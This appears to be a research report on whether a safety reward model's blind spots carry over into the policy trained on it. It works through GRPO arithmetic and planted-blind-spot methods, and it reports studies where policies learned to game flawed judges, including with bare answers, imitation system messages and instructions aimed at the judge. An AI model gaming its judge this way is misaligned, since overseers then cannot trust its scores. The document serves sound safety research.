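# Testing whether a reward model's blind spots pass into the policy trained on it

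## What a reward-model blind spot is and how a policy could inherit it

Developers often use reinforcement learning to make language models safe. The model answers many prompts, each answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy. For arithmetic problems, a short program can score each answer by comparing it with the correct one. No such program exists for harm, so developers use another model, the reward model, to score the answers. Researchers usually call the reward model a judge when it is a classifier or a language model that answers a question about each response.

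A reward-model blind spot is a definable region of requests or answers where the reward model scores harmful answers as safe. A policy trained on those scores may become safe only where the reward model can tell harmful answers from helpful ones. To test for this, experimenters can deliberately blind the reward model to one category of harm (by deleting it from the model's instructions, for instance), train a policy on the resulting scores, and measure how often the policy complies with harmful requests inside and outside that category. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published this full test on a harm category.

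### Judges and what they miss

Developers already use safety scores from models to train widely used systems, including DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of the early, large-scale reinforcement learning because it feared the policy would learn to game them, but added model-based rewards for helpfulness and safety in a later stage. Developers also have a financial reason to use model scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey by statisticians, describes AI judges as a much cheaper substitute for human annotators, and warns that a judge's bias or overconfidence can distort what the policy learns.

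*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) studies one such judge, called Jev. For each answer, Jev takes one yes/no question, either whether the answer meaningfully helps cause harm or whether it declines the request. Jev returns the probability p of a yes, and its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the training setup can pass the case to a second judge. When Jev confidently passes a harmful answer as safe, the second judge never receives the case. The study defines Jev's blind spot as these confident misses.

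A judge's misses do the most damage when they follow a pattern. If a judge lets through a random 2% of harmful answers, a policy gains little, because the next answer of the same sort will probably fail. Suppose another judge has a blind spot for one harm category: it catches everything except help with finding a private person's home address, and such answers make up 2% of the test set. It also scores 98% overall, but a policy that helps stalkers find addresses will pass every time.

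A blind spot can also depend on how a request is worded, whatever its topic. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for the same details about firing a pyrotechnic charge, once bluntly and once in dry, technical language. The model refused the blunt request and fully answered the technical one. o3 is a policy, but a judge with the same weakness would have a blind spot by attack style. It would fail the harmful answer when the request was blunt and pass it when the request sounded like an engineering exercise.

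### How GRPO turns scores into training

Whether a blind spot does any harm depends on what the training algorithm does with the scores. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that DeepSeek described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, the reward model gives each one a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an advantage:

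$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token of the answer gets the same advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a larger change the further the advantage is from zero.

Take groups of 8 and a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let q be the share of the group that passes. The mean reward is then q. The standard deviation, in the usual sample version that divides by 7, is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. A passed answer sits 1 − q above the mean, so its advantage is

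$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

and the same steps give a failed answer $-\sqrt{7q/(8(1-q))}$. Some values:

| Answers that pass | q | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | none fail |

When one answer passes and seven fail, the passing answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, seven times what each passing answer gets when seven pass and one fails. (The version of GRPO in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by 8 instead of 7 inside the standard deviation, which changes 2.47 to 2.65.) In the bottom row every reward equals the mean, so the formula gives zero over zero, and in practice the advantage is zero. A group whose answers all score the same therefore provides no training signal, a known drawback of GRPO that *RePO* (2025)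 points out.

Some evidence suggests that the size of this push matters when a judge has flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems with other language models as judges. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone "{". Early in training, these vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the policy's answers on hard problems, so each accepted answer earned an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. The policy came to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems where the experimenters had first taught it the worthless answers, and in none of the runs on easy problems. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

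Scoring within a group also means that a flawed answer becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers, and the same experiments bear this out. In one run the judge accepted a trick 30% of the time and the policy's ordinary output 26% of the time, and the trick did not become more common. So whether a policy learns to give harmful answers depends on how the judge scores the refusals in the same group, as well as on how lenient it is towards the harmful answers.

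### No-signal and harm-rewarding blind spots

Suppose a safety judge gives safe answers 1 and unsafe answers 0, but wrongly scores answers that help someone find a stranger's address as safe. The policy writes eight answers to such a request, of which seven refuse and one complies. The judge passes all eight, so q is 1 and every advantage is zero. This is a no-signal blind spot, because training on that prompt does not directly encourage or discourage compliance.

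Even a small difference in reward breaks a tie, though, and the formula magnifies that difference because it divides by the spread of the rewards. If the judge returns a graded score and gives the seven refusals 0.50 and the harmful answer 0.51, the harmful answer still gets +2.47, exactly as if the scores had been 0 and 1. Any slight, irrelevant preference of the judge, such as for longer answers, could therefore turn a seemingly neutral blind spot into one that pushes the policy toward harmful answers. A preference for the wording of refusals could push it the other way.

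In a harm-rewarding blind spot, harmful answers earn more than refusals do. This kind arises easily once the reward includes helpfulness, as rewards for chat models usually must, since a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe and of no use. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which the company used for GPT-5, makes the arithmetic plain. Yuan and colleagues describe a reward with two parts, both between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked, and also if it serves the user indirectly, for example by declining with clear reasons and useful alternatives. The reward is the product:

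$$r = h \cdot s$$

When the judge works, the product penalizes harmful answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a full harmful answer has h = 0.9 and a polite refusal with alternatives has h = 0.5. The harmful answer violates the policy, so s = 0 and its reward is 0, while the refusal's reward is 0.5. In a group with one harmful answer and seven such refusals, the harmful answer gets an advantage of −2.47.

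If s is always 1 for this kind of harm, the harmful answer earns 0.9, the refusal still earns 0.5, and the advantage flips to +2.47. The judge doesn't favor harm, but multiplying by 1 has no effect, so the reward depends only on helpfulness.

This can happen even if the judge is only partly blind. The harmful answer wins whenever its safety score exceeds the ratio of the refusal's helpfulness score to its own, here 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A judge that treats a serious harm as a borderline case could therefore let the harmful answer win. Credit for indirect helpfulness narrows the gap in helpfulness, because a refusal with good alternatives scores higher than a bare one. The gap closes only if the helpfulness model rates a good refusal as highly as the answer the user wanted.

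OpenAI's method also gives each safety category its own written specification, which its safety training uses to tell safe outputs from unsafe ones. This design suggests that a missing or badly drafted specification could create a blind spot for that category of harm. But Yuan and colleagues tested the method with its specifications in place, and found that it kept or improved safety in most comparisons with refusal training.

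A penalty for needless refusals can also create a blind spot that rewards harm, even without multiplication. Many developers want to discourage such refusals, so a reward might subtract points when the policy declines a harmless request. If the judge misses a category of harm, it would treat requests in that category as harmless, and the policy would lose points for correctly refusing them.

### Accurate reward models and bad policies

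In theory, a reward model with a very low average error can still make large errors on the answers the policy ends up giving. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including answers that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data. Large errors on those answers may add little to the average.

A paper for ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, formalizes this in theorems. Lukas, who wrote it with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others, summarizes the setup on the forum LessWrong. A reward model has an average error below some small ε on its training data, and a policy is optimal for that reward model. Regret measures how far the policy falls short under the true reward, from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. The training data count as safe only if every reward model within the error limit leads to a policy with regret below some chosen limit.

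The central negative result has a short proof. Suppose the answers of some bad policy make up less than a share ε of the training data. Then there is a reward model that gives those answers very high scores and agrees with the true reward everywhere else. Its average error stays within the limit because the answers are so rare in the data, yet the bad policy is optimal under this reward model. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that learns to give harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any such answers occur in the training data, so the reward model can wrongly score them very highly and lose almost no accuracy.

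If the data give every possible answer some probability, a small enough error in the reward model does guarantee a good policy. But the tolerable error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest answer, and a language model has so many possible answers that this error would be tiny. The researchers also prove a version of the negative result for standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The guarantee still fails there if every prompt has a bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

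These theorems are worst-case results, so a single perverse reward model is enough to make a dataset unsafe, however unlikely ordinary training is to produce it. Lukas says that deep learning usually does better than its worst case. The theorems also assume that the policy ends up exactly optimal. GRPO reinforces only answers that the policy writes, and the answers in the theorem are by construction ones it almost never writes. So a run that samples eight answers per prompt may be unable to reach a theoretical optimum full of cat emojis.

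The theorem also fits some blind spots better than others, because regret is an average over prompts. The cat-emoji policy misbehaves on every prompt, but a policy that fails only on requests for home addresses, which make up 2% of prompts, would have low regret while being thoroughly unsafe on that topic. When a blind spot is limited to one harm category, averaging hides it in the policy just as it does in the judge.

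Theorists have also studied whether the penalty for drift can contain the damage. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it began. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true value plus error. If the error is light-tailed (extreme values are very rare) and independent of true value, loosening the penalty keeps improving the policy. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can earn extremely high rewards with almost no drift and do no better than the starting model. The open reward models they sampled were consistent with light tails, and a bounded reward, such as a judge's score between 0 and 1, rules the catastrophe out. These results are less reassuring for blind spots, where the error depends on true value because the judge overrates an answer precisely when it is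 harmful. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice.

### What the policy might do

The standard objective is the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, where τ sets how strict the penalty is. The policy that maximizes it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt affect this policy.

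In a no-signal blind spot, the judge gives every answer the same reward, so every answer gets the same factor and the policy keeps its starting compliance. If it helped with 20% of address requests before training, it helps with 20% afterwards. This can still be a failure of the judge. If the same training with a complete judge would have brought compliance down to 2%, the missing coverage accounts for the other 18 points. Transfer is this increase in harmful compliance inside the blind spot, relative to a policy trained with the complete judge. It can be large even when the policy is no worse than before training.

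Where a blind spot leads the reward model to score a harmful answer above a refusal, training may make the policy comply more often than it did before. With the earlier rewards of 0.9 for the harmful answer and 0.5 for the refusal, and τ at 0.1, the odds of the harmful answer rise by a factor of $e^4$, about 55. A policy that complied 1% of the time before training would comply roughly 36% of the time at the optimum. Real runs stop short of the optimum, and some use no KL penalty, so this figure only illustrates how sharply compliance can rise.

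But the calculation treats every prompt separately, while a real policy answers all of them with one set of weights, so it may refuse inside the blind spot anyway. Training on weapons, fraud and threats may teach it to refuse harmful requests in general, and requests for a stranger's address may be similar enough for this to carry over. A policy that already refuses nearly always may also never write the harmful answer that a faulty judge would reward. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar in maths, where policies that had not first been taught the worthless answers did not start exploiting them within 300 training steps.

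Shared weights also allow a blind spot to affect the policy's behaviour outside it. If training rewards compliance with one kind of harmful request, the policy may grow more compliant with similar kinds. Training corrects this only where the prompts include those kinds and the policy writes a harmful answer that the judge penalises. The policy may therefore become more compliant with harms that the judge would catch but that never come up in training.

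## Removing a harm category or attack style from a reward model or judge

Testing whether a policy inherits a blind spot requires two judges that differ only in that blind spot. One has full coverage, and the other is the same judge with one harm category or attack style deliberately removed (a planted blind spot). If the second judge still catches most of the harm it should miss, or has also become laxer about other harms, comparing the policies trained on the two judges gives little evidence about inheritance.

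Experimenters can try to create a blind spot by removing information from the judge, such as training examples or a line of its instructions, or by changing its scores directly. Removing information mimics how real blind spots arise, but it may not create one. Changing the scores guarantees a blind spot, but one that few developers would produce by accident.

### Dropping the category from the training data

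A reward model learns from preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. To create a blind spot, experimenters label every pair by harm category, delete the pairs in the chosen category, and train a second reward model on the rest with the same starting weights and settings. This requires a round of labelling and a second training run, which need not be large. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter safety reward model with one pass over the data on eight H100 GPUs (*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*).

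This method can fail because a reward model can recognise a category it never saw in training. It can learn what harmful answers have in common from the remaining categories, and it usually starts from a language model that has already learned a good deal about crime and injury. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, ran a similar experiment on a small classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. They picked four risk topics at random from a public safety dataset, WildGuardMix, deleted all training examples on those topics, and retrained the classifier. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were actually unsafe.

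| Topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without these four |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Removing a topic from the training data created a blind spot only for copyright, and only a partial one. A request for the full text of a novel looks like an ordinary request, which may be why the classifier learned so little about copyright from the other topics. The classifier reads prompts but not answers, so a reward model might behave differently, but a larger model with more background knowledge seems more likely to fill the gap.

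Removing a harm category from a reward model or judge works best when the category is least like other harms. A policy is probably also least likely to extend its refusals to such categories. An experimenter who tries several categories and keeps the one where removal created a blind spot may therefore overestimate how much a typical blind spot transfers to the policy.

Reversing the labels, so that the reward model learns to prefer the harmful answer, would create the blind spot more reliably, but the preference may spread beyond the area where it was taught. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studied reward models that had learned to prefer harmful answers from examples in eight advice domains, including medical, legal and financial advice. The preference carried over to open-ended general questions, while a harmless preference taught in the same way did not.

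### Deleting the category from the judge's instructions

When a judge follows a written rubric, experimenters can delete the clause on one category without changing the model, which takes almost no effort. This doesn't work for some judges, such as Jev in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, which uses one general question about harm and so has no category clause to delete.

Where a clause does exist, deleting it may change little, because the judge can still apply what it learned about harm in training. Jiang and colleagues tested this with their reward model, which reads a safety policy (a list of categories with a guideline for each) and then scores an answer against it. Each test answer violated one category of BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers labelled for harm. The model flagged 84.3% of these answers as unsafe with the full policy, and 71.8% with the relevant category deleted. When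 they replaced the category with a rule that permitted the content, it flagged 13.5%. The rate on other categories moved by only 2 points after the deletion and 4 points after the replacement.

The 71.8% is surprising because Jiang and colleagues had trained the model to follow whatever policy it was given. During training, they dropped categories at random and relabelled an answer as safe if no remaining category covered it. They attributed the remaining strictness to a bias towards common safety norms. Judges without this training could be even harder to blind to a category. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, changed its judgments little when the written policy changed. General chat models adapted more but tended to flag too much.

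A permissive rule therefore works much better than a deletion, provided it replaces the old clause. Jiang and colleagues also tested policies that both banned and permitted the same content. The share of privacy violations flagged fell from 95.6% under the ban alone to 8.8% under both clauses, but the share for financial crime fell only from 94.3% to 82.9%. These rates are rough because they come from 68 and 35 answers. They still suggest that adding an exception to a general ban, the only edit a judge like Jev allows, could make the judge miss most violations in one category and few in another.

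Permissive rules can also be realistic. One test policy in the same work, written for a public prosecutor, permits descriptions of methods for criminal or violent acts because prosecutors have to analyse them. A developer who reused that policy for a general chatbot would unintentionally create a blind spot.

### Overriding the judge's verdict

If a judge still penalizes a harm category or attack style after attempts to remove it, experimenters can leave the judge unchanged and override its output. They label the training prompts in advance, and whenever a prompt falls in the chosen region, a rule replaces the safety score with the score of a safe answer. The labelling is the only extra work. The policies trained with and without the rule use the same judge, so its scoring outside the region cannot differ between them.

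The rule could also act on answers, passing any answer whose content falls in the region. That requires a classifier to sort answers by category throughout training, and its mistakes would create further holes. *ProGuard* (2025) gives some reason for caution. It removed half the categories from the lists that safety classifiers use, and most of the classifiers struggled to tell whether a harmful item belonged to a listed category or to none. Labelling prompts once is safer because there is time to check the labels by hand.

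The override creates a blind spot with exact boundaries, which is unrealistic. A real judge with a blind spot for home addresses might still fail an answer that gloats about stalking and pass one that reads like a genealogy guide. The override passes both, so training doesn't push the policy towards the subtler answer.

An override also removes the small score differences that a real judge can leave inside a blind spot. If the safety score is the whole reward, every answer inside the blind spot gets the same reward, so the policy gets no signal there. Real judges with graded scores also produce ties, but less often than judges with 0/1 verdicts. In the Jev experiments on Llama, 92% of the groups of answers to harmful prompts carried no signal when the researchers rounded the judge's probability to 0 or 1, against 70–75% when they used the probability itself. GRPO magnifies small differences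 within a group, so a policy might drift under a real blind judge but not under an override. Experimenters who want the blind spot to reward harm can combine the override with a helpfulness score.

### Letting harm through with a set probability

A softer version of the override keeps the judge's verdict most of the time. When the full judge flags an answer inside the region, the override changes the verdict to a pass with probability p, giving a catch rate of 1 − p. Experimenters can train at several values of p to see whether harmful compliance rises steadily as the judge gets worse or jumps at some point. Each value needs its own training run.

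What p does depends on the rest of the reward. Take the earlier group of one harmful answer and seven refusals, and suppose the reward is safety alone. The harmful answer's advantage is zero if it slips through and −2.47 if the judge catches it. On average that is

$$-2.47\,(1-p)$$

which is never positive. The misses make the correction rarer but do not encourage harm.

Now multiply safety by helpfulness, again with 0.9 for the harmful answer and 0.5 for a refusal. The harmful answer gets +2.47 if it slips through and −2.47 if the judge catches it, so the average is

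$$2.47p - 2.47(1-p) = 2.47\,(2p-1)$$

In such groups, training pushes the policy towards harm once the judge misses more than half of it. Based on average rewards, the threshold would be slightly higher, at about 0.56, because 0.9p has to exceed 0.5, where p is the judge's miss rate. The thresholds differ because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which gives a small reward advantage as much weight as a large disadvantage.

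This method probably understates the effect of a real judge with the same catch rate, because random misses have no pattern for the policy to exploit.

### Adding a bonus for a chosen feature

The most fully worked example of a planted flaw adds to the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which a judge has one known bias. A clean judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second judge checks only whether the answer shows a chosen feature. The reward is

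$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha \cdot b$$

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments.

They tried four features: particular words, a warm or polite tone, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. They tested each on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, for eight settings in total. For example, in the VerInstruct word setting, the judge rewarded variants of "empower". The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B. The training runs took about 2,000 H100 hours in total.

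The logs record the clean score and the bonus separately, so Wang and colleagues could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus. They defined the onset as the first step where the gap between total and clean reward exceeded one threshold and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature exceeded another. To avoid depending on one arbitrary pair of thresholds, they repeated this with 12 pairs and used the most common onset step. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings.

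| Dataset | Feature rewarded | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio is their explanation for the spread. Over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, they compared how often the feature appeared in good answers (a clean score above 0.5) and in poor ones. If u is the share of good answers that show the feature and v is the share of poor answers that do,

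$$\text{OR} = \frac{u\,(1-v)}{v\,(1-u)}$$

A ratio of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones. Ordinary training on the clean score makes a feature more common when it tends to appear in good answers, so the policy soon receives the bonus often. If the feature tends to appear in poor answers, the clean score discourages it.

Within each dataset, a higher ratio always goes with an earlier onset. The match is weaker across datasets, where the run with the highest ratio has the third-earliest onset. The pattern comes from only six runs, and how often the policy initially writes the feature could also matter. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains the two settings with no exploitation, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench.

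A larger bonus also brought an earlier onset. On HealthBench with rewarded words, the onset came at step 133 with α at 0.3, step 91 at 0.5 and step 70 at 1.0. The size of the bonus had little effect on how fast the format habit spread once it began. On VerInstruct, the share of answers with the rewarded format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% whatever the bonus. The format was hard to produce, and when Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for it directly, the model succeeded in 66% of attempts, against at least 95% for the other features.

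The three policies that exploited their reward got worse at following instructions. On IFBench, a test of this skill, they scored between 23.7 and 27.3, compared with 31.7 for the starting model and 33.3 for the policy trained on the clean reward. The clean reward also comes from a model, but on a sample of answers that two of the researchers scored by hand, it differed from their scores by only 0.095 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

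CHERRL shows that a planted flaw can reliably change a policy, but its features are harmless habits that a good answer can also have. Such an answer can earn both the full clean score and the bonus, which a harmful answer to a dangerous request cannot do. If a refusal scores 1 and a harmful answer scores 0, a bonus of 0.5 for complying still leaves the harmful answer behind. The bonus would not soften the penalty under GRPO either, because the formula divides by the spread of the group's rewards. One harmful answer among seven refusals gets an advantage of −2.47 with any bonus below 1, ties with the refusals at exactly 1, and gets +2.47 above 1. With a judge that gives 0/1 verdicts, a bonus on harm therefore reverses the training signal abruptly instead of shifting it gradually. The random-pass design gives much finer control over a harm category, while bonuses suit blind spots defined by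 the style of the answer.

### Drawing the border of the region

All of these constructions require deciding what the hole covers. "Privacy" is too vague to use because it's unclear whether it includes finding a public official's office address or explaining how data brokers work. Experimenters can settle such cases by splitting the category into subcategories and choosing which ones to include.

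Jiang and colleagues describe a procedure that suits this purpose, though they used it to train their reward model on stricter and looser policies. A language model proposes common subcategories of a harm, such as severed body parts under violence, and adds a new one whenever an unsafe example fits none of them. It then ranks the subcategories by severity and writes a series of guidelines, each forbidding one more subcategory than the last. A looser guideline sometimes caught more harm than a stricter one, so they kept a pair only if the stricter guideline also flagged nearly everything the looser one flagged, with a lower confidence bound above 95% on that share. Even with no exceptions, a pair can pass only if the looser guideline flags at least 59 answers, since $0.05^{1/n}$ exceeds 0.95 only from n = 59. When two of the researchers checked 100 surviving pairs by hand, the intended order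 held in 85%.

Some requests will remain unclear however carefully the definition is worded, and people disagree about them too. In the Jev study, two annotators with shared guidelines labelled 200 answers from the end of training and reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.21, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, labels unclear cases "Needs Caution". This was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-annotated examples, about 13%, and the researchers counted all of them as safe when they trained a permissive classifier. In a test of blind spots, it is better to keep unclear cases in a separate border set, since moving 13% of the examples between safe and unsafe could change the result.

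An attack style is often easier to define than a harm, because experimenters can create it. They take a plain harmful request, rewrite it in the style (a role-play, another language, dry technical prose) and keep both versions. The harm is the same in each, but only the rewritten version falls in the blind spot. If a program does the rewriting, for example by encoding the text, the boundary of the blind spot is exact. If a language model does it, someone has to check that the rewritten request still asks for the same thing.

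Styles also occur naturally, so the definition has to allow for that. For the format feature in CHERRL, Wang and colleagues counted an imposed three-part structure but not plain numbered lists of three, which appear in ordinary answers. Five of the researchers then rated how strongly the rewarded feature showed in 120 answers, without knowing which stage of training each answer came from. On average, two raters gave the same rating 85% of the time. They had defined the features themselves and done a calibration round, so outsiders would probably agree less. Still, their agreement was far higher than the Jev annotators' agreement on harm.

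Choosing an attack style as the blind spot also limits which methods can create it. Rubrics usually list harms, not styles, so there may be no clause to delete. A judge that is given only the answer cannot have a blind spot for the wording of the request. The override works in every case because its rule can apply to the request itself.

### Requests that belong to two categories

Suppose the blind spot covers privacy, and someone asks for an ex-partner's address in order to threaten her. Under the usual labelling rule, the judge should still fail a harmful answer because the request also involves violence. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains separate models for helpfulness and harm, counts an answer as safe only if it is harmless in all 14 categories. Jiang and colleagues likewise count an answer as unsafe if it violates any category still in the policy. With an override, the experimenters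 have to add this rule themselves, or the override will also pass answers that help with violence whenever an address is involved.

Overlap between categories causes more trouble when experimenters delete training data. An item in Aegis2.0 can carry several harm categories, and its main category is the one most annotators chose, with ties broken at random. If experimenters delete only the items whose main category is privacy, the reward model still learns to reject privacy violations from the remaining items that some annotators marked as such. Deleting every item that anyone marked as privacy avoids this, but it also removes examples of threats and fraud, which may create blind spots in those categories too. Which error is worse depends on the category, so it makes sense to try both and compare their effects on the reward model.

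A strict filter is the safer choice for evaluation prompts. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used one to test whether an intervention on one harm category carries over to another. It had a model assign every applicable category to each example, kept the examples that belonged to category X but not category Y, and checked by hand that none of Y remained. It also removed anything that belonged to X from the Y test set, and skipped a comparison when fewer than 50 examples of X were left. A blind-spot test can do the same and report the overlapping requests separately, because a user could get a forbidden request past the judge by wrapping it in the category the judge misses.

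### Checking the hole before training

Whatever the method, experimenters should measure the blind spot before training a policy against the judge. They collect answers with human harm labels from inside the blind spot, at its border and outside it, and score them all with both judges. They then compute each judge's false-pass rate, the share of harmful answers it accepts, in each region. The set should include answers written by the starting policy, because the judge will score such answers during training. It should also include refusals and harmless answers, to show whether the blinded judge has become stricter or laxer about them.

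These made-up figures show what the check might find.

| Judge | Inside | Border | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | 6% | 10% | 5% |
| Blinded, clean hole | 91% | 45% | 6% |
| Blinded, leaking hole | 93% | 78% | 34% |
| Blinded, hole closed by itself | 15% | 12% | 5% |

A judge with a clean hole is ready to use in training. If the hole leaks, a policy that became less safe on outside topics might have learned from a judge that was blind there too, so the experimenters need a narrower deletion or an override. If the hole is closed, the two judges are nearly the same, and finding no transfer would not show whether blind spots pass into the policy. If every test answer really was harmful, the judge used by Jiang and colleagues had a false-pass rate of 15.7% on the target category under the full written policy. Deleting the clause raised that rate only to 28.2%, which left the hole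 closed, and the permissive rule produced a clean hole by raising it to 86.5% with little change elsewhere.

The first row of the table matters as much as the others because the full-coverage judge has natural blind spots. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers in one human-labelled test set, about 11%. If the full-coverage judge already misses much of the chosen category, removing that category changes little, and another category would make a better test. Labels from a second model cannot replace the human ones, because Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of those 30 answers, while independent errors would have overlapped on about 3.

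Sample size limits what the check can show. With 100 harmful answers in a region and a false-pass rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 percentage points either way. Public datasets often have far fewer harmful answers for a single category. Of the single-category test answers that Jiang and colleagues used, 166 fell under violence and 3 under terrorism.

For a judge with graded scores, the false-pass rate can also miss part of the effect, because a harmful answer can score below the pass mark but above the refusals in its group. The experimenters should also count how often each judge scores a harmful answer above a refusal to the same prompt.

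If the provider of a commercial judge updates it partway through a project, the check has to be run again. The Jev researchers did this when a new version came out. Rescoring all 4,324 test answers cost 14 cents, and the old and new versions agreed on at least 98% of the answers in every dataset.

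## Estimating before training whether the policy will reach the blind spot

Blinding a judge affects training only if the policy writes harmful answers that the judge misses. If the starting policy refuses every request for a stranger's address, the full judge and the blinded judge will score its answers much the same, and the two trained policies should behave alike. The experimenters might then conclude that policies don't inherit blind spots, even though their policy never wrote the harmful answers needed to test this.

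In their maths experiments, Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against a judge that policies had exploited in an earlier study. Only 5 of the model's 76,800 answers were worthless answers of the kinds they were tracking, and it never learned to exploit the judge. When they taught the model to write such answers occasionally before training it against the same judge, it exploited the judge in all three runs on hard problems.

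They also used a positive control to confirm that 300 training steps were enough for exploitation to appear. They built a judge that accepted every answer without a boxed final result, and the policy exploited it from step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers.

### Exposure

A flawed answer can become more common through reward only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions into one number, called exposure:

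$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot F$$

N is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, p is the share of them that follow a given pattern (the propensity), and F is the judge's false-pass rate on that pattern. Their product, N × p × F, is the expected number of flawed answers that earn a reward at each step.

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers a step, 2% of them follow the pattern, and the judge accepts 60% of those. The exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3 rewarded answers a step. The lowest exposure at which a pattern took hold in the main experiments was 1.92, so this pattern would be a risk. If the judge always accepts a pattern but the policy writes it only once in 1,000 answers, the exposure is just 0.26.

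Experimenters can measure both the false-pass rate and the policy's propensity to produce each pattern before any reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues measured the false-pass rate by submitting an example of each pattern as the answer to 471 problems and counting how often the judge accepted it. To measure the propensity, they sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% of the number it would write in a full run.

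### Testing exposure on maths judges

The study tracked 14 patterns of worthless answer, including stray symbols, random characters, bare assertions of correctness, imitation system messages, instructions aimed at the judge, and the opening words of a solution with nothing after them. The model wrote these on its own only 19 times in 174,760 answers. Even if a judge had accepted them all, the exposure would have been below 0.03.

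Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities themselves. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They split the patterns into three groups and rotated the doses across three random seeds, an arrangement called a Latin square:

| Patterns | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
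|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (5 patterns) | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Group B (5 patterns) | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Group C (4 patterns) | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

A given judge accepts a pattern equally often for every seed, but the dose varies up to thirteenfold across seeds. The design can therefore separate the effect of the policy's habits from that of the judge's flaws.

The study had seven judges and 36 main runs. Four judges had six runs each, three seeds on hard problems and three on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues held back the other three judges to see whether the findings carried over, and gave them three runs each on hard problems. In the last three runs, the model had learned no patterns. Every ten steps, the policy wrote 200 answers to test problems, and the researchers measured the share that followed a given pattern, were wrong and still fooled the judge. They counted the pattern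 as exploited once that share had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

Exploitation appeared in 12 runs. The table compares exposure with each of its factors as a way to predict it.

| Measure taken before training | Named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-pass rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

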